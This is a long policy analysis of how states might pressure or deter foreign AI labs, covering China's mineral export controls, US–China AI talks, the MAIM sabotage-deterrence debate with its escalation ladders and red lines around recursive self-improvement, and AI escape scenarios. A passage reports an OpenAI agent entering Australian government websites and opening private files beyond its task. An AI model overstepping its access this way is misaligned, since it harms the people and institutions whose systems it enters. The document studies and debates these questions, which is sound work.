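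Beijing suspended the October rules for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. In return, Washington held off several tariffs, including an extra 100% tariff that was about to take effect. It also suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one. China therefore used its controls to win tariff relief and one technology concession within weeks, far faster than the United States got anything from the Dutch.

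China has maintained the threat since then. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January. Its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems, is also suspended until 27 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April licensing rules and a ban on exports to American military users remain in force.

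None of this ended the American controls on AI chips. On 16 November, a week after Beijing extended the truce, the US Commerce Department tightened them again. The new limits also cover chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If China couldn't use a mineral shortage to get the chips it wanted, it probably couldn't use one to halt the most valuable American AI projects.

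Using the threat also weakens it. American officials now describe critical minerals as a national security priority and urge other countries to find new suppliers. New mines and refineries will take years to develop, but each one that opens outside China will slightly reduce China's leverage.

### Closing markets and imposing sanctions

A government can threaten to shut a lab out of its market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company switched off ChatGPT there. The service returned about a month later with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and age checks. Italy got these changes quickly because they were cheap and concerned what OpenAI did in Italy, but few companies would abandon a major research project to keep one national market.

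China has less market access to withdraw, because the leading American labs don't sell their models there. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says that Chinese companies have also ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they are allowed to buy, because China is trying to build its own. China buys so little from the labs and their suppliers that threatening to stop would give it little leverage.

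Sanctions can cut a company off from parts as well as customers. In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan, and cut off its supply of batteries. Skydio had to ration them to one per drone while it looked for other suppliers. The United States put the Chinese lab now called Z.AI on its export blacklist in January 2025, and Z.AI went on releasing models. The sanctions made business harder for both companies, but neither gave up its main work. Sanctions can also punish conduct already under way, as Bessent threatened to do over distillation.

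### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China now have a forum where either could raise such demands. On 20 September 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and their governments announced a dialogue and an incident channel. The next exchange is due by November (Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

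The agenda is modest. Bessent hoped for agreed procedures on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and groups that misuse AI, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quotes him on a plan to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has publicly asked the other to halt or inspect a lab.

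It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, but there appears to be no public account of it. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself.

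No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that both countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

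A channel for warnings could still be very useful. If a large training run failed during a crisis, Washington could at least ask Beijing about it before blaming a saboteur. But both sides accepted the channel easily because it doesn't slow either of them down.

### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models, a system for reporting incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

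A foreign government might therefore find that a lab's own chief executive is more willing than the host to accept international rules. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports. The two companies' requests also omit the hardest part, since neither man proposed letting Chinese inspectors into his data centres. A company can support rules for everyone much more easily than it can accept a halt that applies only to itself.

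The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but either the United States or China can veto them. Beijing prefers a broader forum. Its foreign ministry said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. China could gather support there from the many countries that have no leading lab and want a say in the rules. This coalition could embarrass Washington and set standards for other countries, but it could not make an American lab follow them at home.

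### Australia confronts OpenAI

Australia had to deal with a lab directly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting data on Australian public health got into three government websites. One was a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where the agent opened private files containing general data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

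OpenAI discovered the breach only in August. On 10 September it emailed a general inbox at an Australian agency, and the message took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman earlier that month, a week before the company formally told the government.

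Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to Altman, who admitted that OpenAI had "issues with protocols". White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian MPs in October and described new internal safeguards. This was a quick response for a medium-sized country to get from a foreign company.

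Australia had much less success with punishment. A government review found that the agent had broken no existing law. Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Albanese has since promised a regulator, compulsory reporting of such incidents and large penalties. His government is also considering a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

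OpenAI and Anthropic have told Parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). Their support makes the reform easier to pass, but it also suggests that the duty won't burden them much. Australia had an obvious right to an answer when it asked about an intrusion into its own computers, but it would have a far weaker claim to tell OpenAI what it may train in Texas.

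### Why the host might refuse

The host may not believe the lab is dangerous. Trump calls AI "almost completely good", though he adds that it needs watching. A rival could share intelligence to change his mind, as American officials did with Rutte, but doing so would reveal what it knew about the lab and perhaps how it found out. The host would also suspect the rival of exaggerating in order to catch up.

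A host that sees the danger may still want to stay ahead. At the UN, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. Bessent argues that the American labs' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also says that the labs can slow down whenever they like, which leaves the decision to the companies and doesn't commit the government to anything.

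Some Americans want the same limits on AI that a worried rival would want. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause that Congress chose would last longer than one adopted under pressure from Beijing. But if China loudly demanded a pause, opponents could portray its American supporters as doing China's work.

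Pressure, like an attack, could also bring the lab closer to its government, which might fund it, guard it and hide its work. In a mild example, American pressure over the MATCH Act has led Dutch ministers to advocate for ASML.

Time limits the rival's leverage more than any of these. Suppose a halt would do the host 10 units of harm, inspection 4 and a public promise 1, while the rival's trade restrictions do 0.5 a month. If the lab is two years from decisive capability, holding out does the host 12 units of harm, so it should accept even the halt. If the lab is six months away, holding out does only 3, and the promise is the only demand worth accepting. To make a halt worth accepting with six months left, the rival would have to more than triple the monthly harm.

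The rival may lose less by offering something in return. With six months left, a reward worth 2 would reduce the host's net loss from inspection from 4 to 2, which is less than its loss from holding out. The rival could offer minerals or limits on its own AI, and a deal would let the host say that it got something. But the host has to believe that the rival won't come back with a new demand, and the Dutch have learned to doubt that because they face a third demand after two concessions over ASML.

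Negotiations rarely move as fast as a rival would need. The MATCH Act was still a bill in late November, and its 150-day deadline alone is more than three times as long as Anthropic kept Mythos unannounced. Governments can strike a bargain within weeks when both are losing money, as they did in the rare-earth truce, but that truce mostly restored trade that both wanted.

### What allies can do

Allies can get some of these things without threats. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested leading American models before release under voluntary agreements with the labs, a limited form of inspection that no American lab would offer to a Chinese agency. An ally can also negotiate guaranteed access to models or shared warnings of incidents, and the host has less reason to suspect an ally of wanting to cripple the lab. Marles argues that Australia must engage with the leading companies if it wants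 any influence over AI.

Allies can also lobby openly inside the host's political system. By June, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short period to argue against the ASML restrictions, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). If a Chinese minister lobbied Congress for limits on OpenAI, Congress would probably become less willing to impose them.

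Some American allies could apply much harder pressure than China can. ASML's chipmaking machines are Dutch and their mirrors and lenses are German, while Japan supplies other essential equipment and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. If those governments withheld supplies together, the American labs would eventually stop growing. The governments would also hurt their own companies and risk losing American military protection, so they would need to be very frightened to try it.

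## Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

If the host country won't restrain a lab, a rival state can threaten to sabotage the lab's work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think such threats could keep the peace between AI powers. They describe a condition, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state makes an outright bid for dominance because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

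### The escalation ladder

The threatened response follows an *escalation ladder*, a series of steps from mild to severe. A rival begins by spying on the project. It then moves on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks probably won't be necessary. The top step is broader hostilities, in which the rival threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

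Escalating slowly gives the developer several chances to back down. In *Refining MAIM*, his paper for MIRI, David Abecassis adds another reason for starting with the milder steps: the attacker may not know whether they work until it tries them. He also points out that the last step changes the kind of deterrence. Ruining a training run deters by denial, because it makes the project fail, but attacking a naval base over an AI project deters by punishment. Denial is usually more stable, provided the other side believes the attacker can make the project fail.

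Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to maintain the balance. They want governments to tell each other what steps they would take to escalate and which AI projects would trigger them. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and better cyberattacks, so that states don't have to resort to missiles. They say governments should press each other for inspections too. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state should avoid hardening its AI projects in ways that its rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

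In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it had started. Advising a country to leave some of its most valuable buildings open to attack follows a similar idea, though it is odd by ordinary military standards.

### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a forecast that states will sabotage dangerous AI projects, or threaten to, and that developers will hold back as a result. It is also a recommendation that governments prepare for this and keep the balance stable.

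Proponents of MAIM have made different claims about whether it already exists. The abstract of the 2025 paper says that MAIM "already describes" the AI superpowers' position, but a later answer in the paper says only that the condition may soon exist. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion article by supporters of MAIM, expects it to become the default as countries recognize the possibility, and urges preparation now.

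The stronger claim is partly true, because large AI projects need a great many chips in a few places, and several states could damage these sites. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article treats this vulnerability and the motive to exploit it as the factual core of the idea. But deterrence also requires the developer to expect an attack and change its plans.

Early in 2026, the RAND analyst Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China "seems to be thinking this way". American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports said Chinese officials saw a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Abecassis wonders why, apart from export controls, nobody seems to be using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress already. Perhaps no project has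 yet come close enough to decisive capability to frighten anyone, in which case MAIM would be a forecast about a later period.

A government could accept the forecast that rivals will sabotage AI projects but reject the recommendation to leave its data centres exposed. It could harden them and threaten to retaliate instead. A government could also doubt that rivals will act but wish they would, because it wants everyone to slow down.

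Delaney sets out three outcomes to weigh in judging the recommendation. MAIM could escalate into nuclear war, it could lead to a negotiated joint slowdown, or China could do nothing while the United States races ahead alone. People who think researchers need a long pause to make superintelligence safe will accept more risk of war to get one than people who think safety is achievable at full speed or who would hate to share the future with China.

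### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM echoes *mutual assured destruction* (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither dared to attack first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, and find that AI lacks some of them and may lack the rest.

| What MAD relies on | The position with AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
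|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a nuclear weapon | No step in AI development is unmistakably too far |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Labs may work in secret, and outsiders can't easily judge how dangerous a model is |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can disguise themselves |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation almost certainly works | Sabotage may fail, and a lab can rebuild or move |
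| Governments rarely lose control of the weapons | An AI system might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | They don't yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike, and a sabotaged training run fails whether or not anyone identifies the culprit. They also note that MAD has lasted even though events often strained its assumptions.

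They are right about retaliation. A Chinese attack on an American training run wouldn't prevent American hackers from attacking a Chinese one. The problem of attribution is harder to dismiss. Damage slows a lab whoever causes it, but it can deter a government only if that government knows the damage was an attack and has a good idea who was behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja want the early steps of the ladder to show a rival's growing discomfort. Covert sabotage does this poorly, because the better the rival hides it, the less the other government learns from it. The rival could admit to it privately, but that would give up secrecy and invite retaliation.

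Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAD was stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first, before the other side's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison shows that states will use force against a project they fear, but not that the threat of force makes the other side hold back. Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage until the United States and Israel bombed its plants.

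### Five premises

Without the nuclear analogy, the argument for MAIM has five premises:

1. If one state alone had superintelligence, it would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals will notice the attempt in time.
3. They are able to disable it.
4. They are willing to.
5. The developer knows this and holds back.

The forecast depends on all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. The recommendation depends less on them, because talks about red lines could prevent a misunderstanding even if nobody were deterred.

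Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions that he draws from the general theory of deterrence. Three concern the red line. It must be impossible to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The state's ability and will to carry out its threat must both be credible. The threatened loss must outweigh the possible gain, and the other side must respond to gains and losses. He thinks MAIM's main weakness is its red lines.

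### The danger of coming second

Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about a permanent advantage in inventing superweapons than about any particular one. A state with superhuman AI scientists could keep fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could counter the old ones.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the gap would grow so large. They argue that the leading countries might stay only months apart, or that the follower might steal the model, or that the follower's nuclear forces might survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. They note that most leading labs plan for one, and argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that the labs are wrong.

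Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, not a sudden leap, and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and a working product. If so, no single moment would give one side control over the others. This argument is persuasive for missiles and submarines, which have to be manufactured and tested, but less so for cyberweapons, which need no factory. Mazarr also accepts that governments could act on a mistaken fear of a sudden leap.

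Rivals may fear an AI that escapes its developer's control as much as one that stays under it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be alarmed by a state that attempted a recursion, in which AI builds more capable AI, because they would share the consequences if it went wrong. This fear makes deterrence a little easier, since a developer who shares it sees less to gain from continuing.

### How precise a red line must be

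Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that outsiders can't reliably see how far a lab has got. This objection applies directly to the second premise. A rival also has to know what to look for. Hendrycks's example of a red line is an intelligence recursion carried out by thousands of AIs.

Abecassis thinks this line comes too late. If a recursion produced decisive capability in days or weeks, a rival would hardly have time to confirm that it had begun. The line is also vulnerable to *salami slicing*, the tactic of advancing in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a fight. Labs hand over research to AI gradually, so a rival would have to decide which step justified an attack.

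Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would catch ordinary commercial products, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. Another difficulty is that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training has finished.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals haven't said exactly how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney adds that NATO countries don't say exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

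The power grid is weak evidence because nobody knows how many governments wanted to attack it. The examples also involve acts that are easy to detect, unlike progress in AI. A government may not know how large a blackout must be to bring retaliation, but everyone can see a blackout. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to an invasion of Taiwan, but the invasion itself would be obvious. With automated research, a rival would be unsure both where the threshold was and how close the lab had come to it.

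Vagueness also affects cautious and bold governments differently. Suppose each small increase in automation carries a 2% chance of provoking sabotage. A government that considers only the next step will probably take it, and then the one after that. After 35 steps, the chance that it has provoked sabotage is slightly above 50%. A government that looked ahead might stop much earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. They want governments to keep talking so that each learns how the other would react to particular developments. The US–China dialogue could do this, but its public agenda so far covers incidents and testing, not what would provoke an attack.

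A workable red line might prohibit an act, such as letting AI systems launch large training runs without human approval, rather than a level of ability. Both governments could understand that rule, but neither could tell from satellite images whether the other was following it.

### Using threats to obtain transparency

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that it needn't rely on spies alone. Abecassis calls this circular. The state hopes to get a view inside the lab by threatening to attack when the lab crosses a red line, but the threat has little force until the state can see whether the lab has crossed it.

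According to Abecassis, a rival that can't find the AI project it wants to stop could instead threaten something it can find, such as harmless AI projects or targets that have nothing to do with AI. That would be blackmail, and states have good reason to resist it. Even if a state gave in, the rival would have to examine very carefully whatever the state chose to show it.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this directly. Their closest answer is a sequence in which states begin with the espionage and sabotage they are already capable of, and add formal verification later. This makes the problem less circular because the rival starts with some knowledge. Satellite images and a few informants can give it enough evidence to justify asking questions, even if it doesn't have enough to justify an attack.

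A lab's response to an inspection request is also evidence of whether it is dangerous. In the earlier false-alarm example, 40 of the 183 alarms came from labs close to decisive capability and 143 from harmless ones. Suppose the rival asks for an inspection after each alarm, and all 40 dangerous labs refuse. If half of the harmless labs also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, about 36% of refusals come from dangerous labs, compared with 22% of alarms. If only a tenth of the harmless labs refuse, about 74% of refusals come from dangerous labs.

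A refusal to admit inspectors reveals little while inspections are rare, because any large company would refuse to show its code to a foreign government. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that hardened its project and dismissed demands for transparency would give "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions, which is too strong today. Their claim would be more reasonable if both countries already admitted inspectors, since a refusal would then reveal much more. Even then, a dangerous lab could let the inspectors in and hide the work.

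Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that governments won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage could give them one. But a threat is more likely to speed up an exchange that both sides see some use in than to force one on a government that expects only to lose from it.

### Keeping the project vulnerable

The third premise is that rivals can disable a project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable because their data centers are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block chip supply chains for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a lab needs for the race.

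Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to doubt that a rival could stop a whole country's AI development. A rival would need to hit far fewer targets to disable one company's most advanced project, although covert sabotage would probably only delay it.

Delaney suggests a way to make a finished model less useful without destroying it. China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or simply claim that it had. American commanders might then be reluctant to trust the model with weapons or military planning. Bluffing would take China very little effort, and the lab would struggle to prove that there was no hidden code.

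Under MAIM, labs would also have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let states in, as Barnett and Scher point out. Hendrycks and colleagues favour this combination. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that introduced their paper, puts protection against terrorists ahead of protection against superpowers. Delaney's list of policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM likewise includes not aiming for SL5, the highest security level in RAND's scheme.

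The target security level would be roughly RAND's SL3, which should stop a criminal group but not a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. Keeping security at that level would be hard. A criminal group that bought government hacking tools from someone like Peter Williams could get past defences designed for ordinary criminals. AI is also making hackers more capable, and a lab that kept strengthening its defences to stay ahead of criminals might eventually shut out some states as well.

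A lab also can't choose which states get in or what they do once inside. Security weak enough to let China disrupt a training run also lets Russia steal the model. The commenter who defends MAIM isn't troubled by theft and considers it arguably a form of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the country that built the model and the one that stole it. A government that also worried about terrorists would be less comfortable with theft, because every stolen copy would have to be guarded from them too.

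### Willingness to attack

Wildeford and Delaney note that training a model is now considered normal and legitimate, while firing missiles at a data centre is considered unacceptable. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating large training runs as something close to an act of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that mutual assured destruction (MAD) would have sounded absurd in 1930, and that attitudes to superintelligence could change as quickly once security officials understand the danger. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, described threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that sabotages a rival seeking total dominance is defending itself against an aggressor.

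Threatening sabotage works best against a government that has announced a bid for dominance. A lab that trains a model to sell programming help could be building the same model that might later be used for recursive self-improvement. From abroad, a commercial project and a bid for dominance would look alike, so a rival could wreck a foreign company whose project was harmless.

States need much less resolve to take the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies spy on foreign technology, and military hackers prepare attacks on it, even when little is at stake. China would need far more resolve to launch missiles at the American mainland. Delaney notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States could recognise as carrying a conventional warhead. Before a missile reached the data centre, Washington might think it was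 under nuclear attack.

China would also have to convince Washington that its threat was serious. It has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials could dismiss a genuine one. Delaney counters that escalating step by step would show that China meant it.

The developer's government can try to discourage an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks agreed red lines and steps. The commenter who defends MAIM concedes that threatening all-out retaliation could offer protection, but says it would be destabilising.

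With both sides making threats, a mistake could be very dangerous. Rehman and colleagues expected them to watch each other with almost paranoid intensity, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The steps that Hendrycks and Khoja propose would reduce that danger only if both governments had agreed on them before the crisis.

### Whether losing the project is enough to deter

Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by suffering a successful attack on it, because either way it ends up without the programme. It might as well carry on and hope that any attack fails.

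Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals threatened only the most dangerous methods, such as recursion, the state would have a reason to choose safer ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state facing such a response would race regardless of the consequences.

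The part about safer methods best answers the objection because it gives the state a third choice. Suppose ordinary AI development is worth 30 to the state. A recursion is worth 100 if it succeeds, but a successful attack destroys the programme and leaves 0. The state should attempt the recursion only if its chance of success is above 30%, so a rival that could stop more than 70% of attempts would deter it. If holding back also left the state with 0, as the objection assumes, any chance of success would be worth taking.

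Deterrence is much harder if the attack only causes a delay. Suppose a failed recursion leaves a damaged programme that is still worth 25 units. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds about 7%, so the rival would have to stop over 93% of attempts to deter it. If the rival also retaliated against every attempt, successful or not, and each retaliation inflicted a loss of 20 units, the chance of success would have to exceed 33%. This fits Abecassis's conclusion that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

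Distrust also makes holding back less attractive. In the version where an attack destroys everything, suppose the state sees a 20% chance that its rival will become dominant unless the state gets there first, and counts that dominance as a loss of 100. The state would then attempt the recursion at any chance of success above 20%, instead of 30%. Inspections could raise this threshold again by showing that the rival wasn't racing in secret.

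Leaders may not calculate like this. Abecassis thinks some would avoid a large gamble even if it had the better average outcome, while others would take extreme risks out of fear or ambition. He also doubts that either the United States or China would be content with second place.

Threats of sabotage could even speed up the race. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. So a developer that believed it was close to superintelligence would have a reason to hurry. Agreeing on earlier steps would help only if the rival anticipated the developer's final sprint.

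### Earlier red lines

Abecassis suggests keeping the threat of sabotage but moving the red line to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals can see both far more easily than a recursion, in which AI systems autonomously develop better AI, and they would have years to respond instead of weeks.

But the line would also forbid a great deal of AI that isn't dangerous. MIRI accepts this because it wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI altogether. A government that wants AI's economic benefits would find such a line much harder to accept than a ban on recursion and, as argued above, would have less reason to respect the line if doing so left it with little. Bombing a data centre would also be harder to justify when the danger is several years away.

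A limit on computing power would also need regular tightening. If better methods kept halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level after two years to hold capability steady. Labs will already have built the chips and data centres, so each cut would require them to give something up, which would turn deterrence into compellence.

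### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is almost the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to make attacks less likely. The United States would also watch China's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. To make attacks less useful, it would make its own society and AI systems hard to disrupt.

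Mazarr wants transparency and public assurances, but he also wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI system. Chinese officials who saw computers disappearing from view might doubt the assurances. His approach also depends on his expectation that AI progress will be gradual, and he concedes that a single, profound threshold could change the calculation.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience. Under this strategy, the United States would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-based weapons and make its own AI industry better able to withstand attack, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If this worked, coming second would no longer threaten the country's survival, and the United States would have less reason to attack a rival that was ahead.

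Rideout is attractive because it doesn't require trust or an accurate estimate of when AGI will arrive. But it mainly reassures the country that adopts it. China would feel safer only if it had similar protection, and it might see American countermeasures against its weapons as preparations for an attack. The United States would also have to prepare for weapons that nobody has invented yet.

Patell and Guest propose a strategy of credible restraint to address the fear of what a dominant state would do. The United States could develop powerful AI, but would try to show that it wouldn't use that AI to threaten other countries' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

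Restraint can be useful even if it leaves some doubt. In the earlier example, the rival faced a 6% risk of disaster, partly because it saw a 30% chance that a dominant host would destroy it. If American assurances reduced that 30% to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 4%. This gain of 2 units is larger than the 1.5 that covert sabotage offered, and it requires no attack.

A promise alone might not achieve even that much. One of the more concrete measures Patell and Guest consider is writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. Delaney describes a strong version, in which American models would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and would block attempts to build a model without the same rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such strict limits. Beijing would also need some way to check that the model had the rule and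 that the US military wasn't using a different model. And American restraint wouldn't protect other countries from a model that escaped its makers' control.

Some of these proposals are incompatible. MAIM relies on rivals being able to destroy each other's data centres, while Mazarr's plan and Rideout would protect them. Better verification is easier to agree on. Delaney recommends that governments invest in it whatever they think of MAIM, because any agreement to pause or limit AI would need it.

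## Does it matter that the lab is private?

A promise of restraint would come from the United States government, which doesn't own the labs. Private ownership might calm a rival, since a company makes its money from sales and has no army. Private ownership might also make little difference, because the host state can buy or seize what the company builds. Or it might alarm the rival more, because the company could act on its own and nobody could make promises for it.

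### Customers but no army

A company with a very capable model mostly wants to sell it, and foreign customers share in the benefits. The company can't blockade a port or annex territory by itself, whereas a government that built the same model would have armed forces ready to use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues come close to this view when they criticise the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, which a commission that advises the US Congress had recommended. They picture the government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence and win a strategic monopoly. They argue that satellites would easily spot the compound and that China would not wait for the project to succeed.

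However, they also write that corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". MAIM applies to any project that a rival finds unacceptably risky, whoever owns it. So the desert compound would be provocative mainly because of its declared aim, which an ordinary company doesn't have. A private lab would be more provocative if its executives talked about beating China.

Sales also reassure only the customers, so not China, and only until the lab keeps its best system to itself.

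### The host can buy what it doesn't own

Patell and Guest give three reasons why private ownership matters less than it seems:

- The government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that stay independent. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
- The government and the labs may become more closely entwined later.
- Adversaries may believe that the ties are close even if they aren't.

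The United States already arms itself in the way the first reason describes. Private contractors build most of its weapons, and a fighter jet is no less threatening to foreign militaries because a private company built it.

Evidence for the last reason comes from China. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The next year it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen. According to Lawfare, many people saw that match as a "battle of man and machine". DeepMind was based in London, belonged to an American company and sold nothing to any army.

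Xiao's 2025 dissertation, *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how China's military reacted to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Xiao used the synthetic control method, which combines comparable series into an artificial one that closely follows the real series before an event, then uses the gap that opens afterwards to estimate the event's effect. Military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo, which Xiao calls a "Sputnik moment" for China. In these texts, researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American power. In a passage that Patell and Guest quote, Xiao says they viewed private firms' capabilities "as an extension of state capabilities".

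The study is better evidence than a theorist's guess about Beijing, because it records what people in a rival's armed forces wrote. But those people were researchers, not the leaders who would order an attack. They also responded to AlphaGo by trying to catch up through more research. The study shows that private ownership didn't stop the Chinese military from seeing a strategic threat, but it doesn't show whether private ownership would have made sabotage more or less likely.

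A rival that doubts the host's control over the lab should still see a somewhat smaller danger. The 6% risk of disaster in the running example assumed that the host could use whatever the lab built. If the rival thinks there is a 70% chance of that, the risk falls to 4.2%, which is more than double the 2% at which covert sabotage became worthwhile. Private ownership would change the decision only if the rival put the host's chance of getting the capability below one in three.

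### How close the labs are to Washington

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of whether a lab can refuse its own government. The company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

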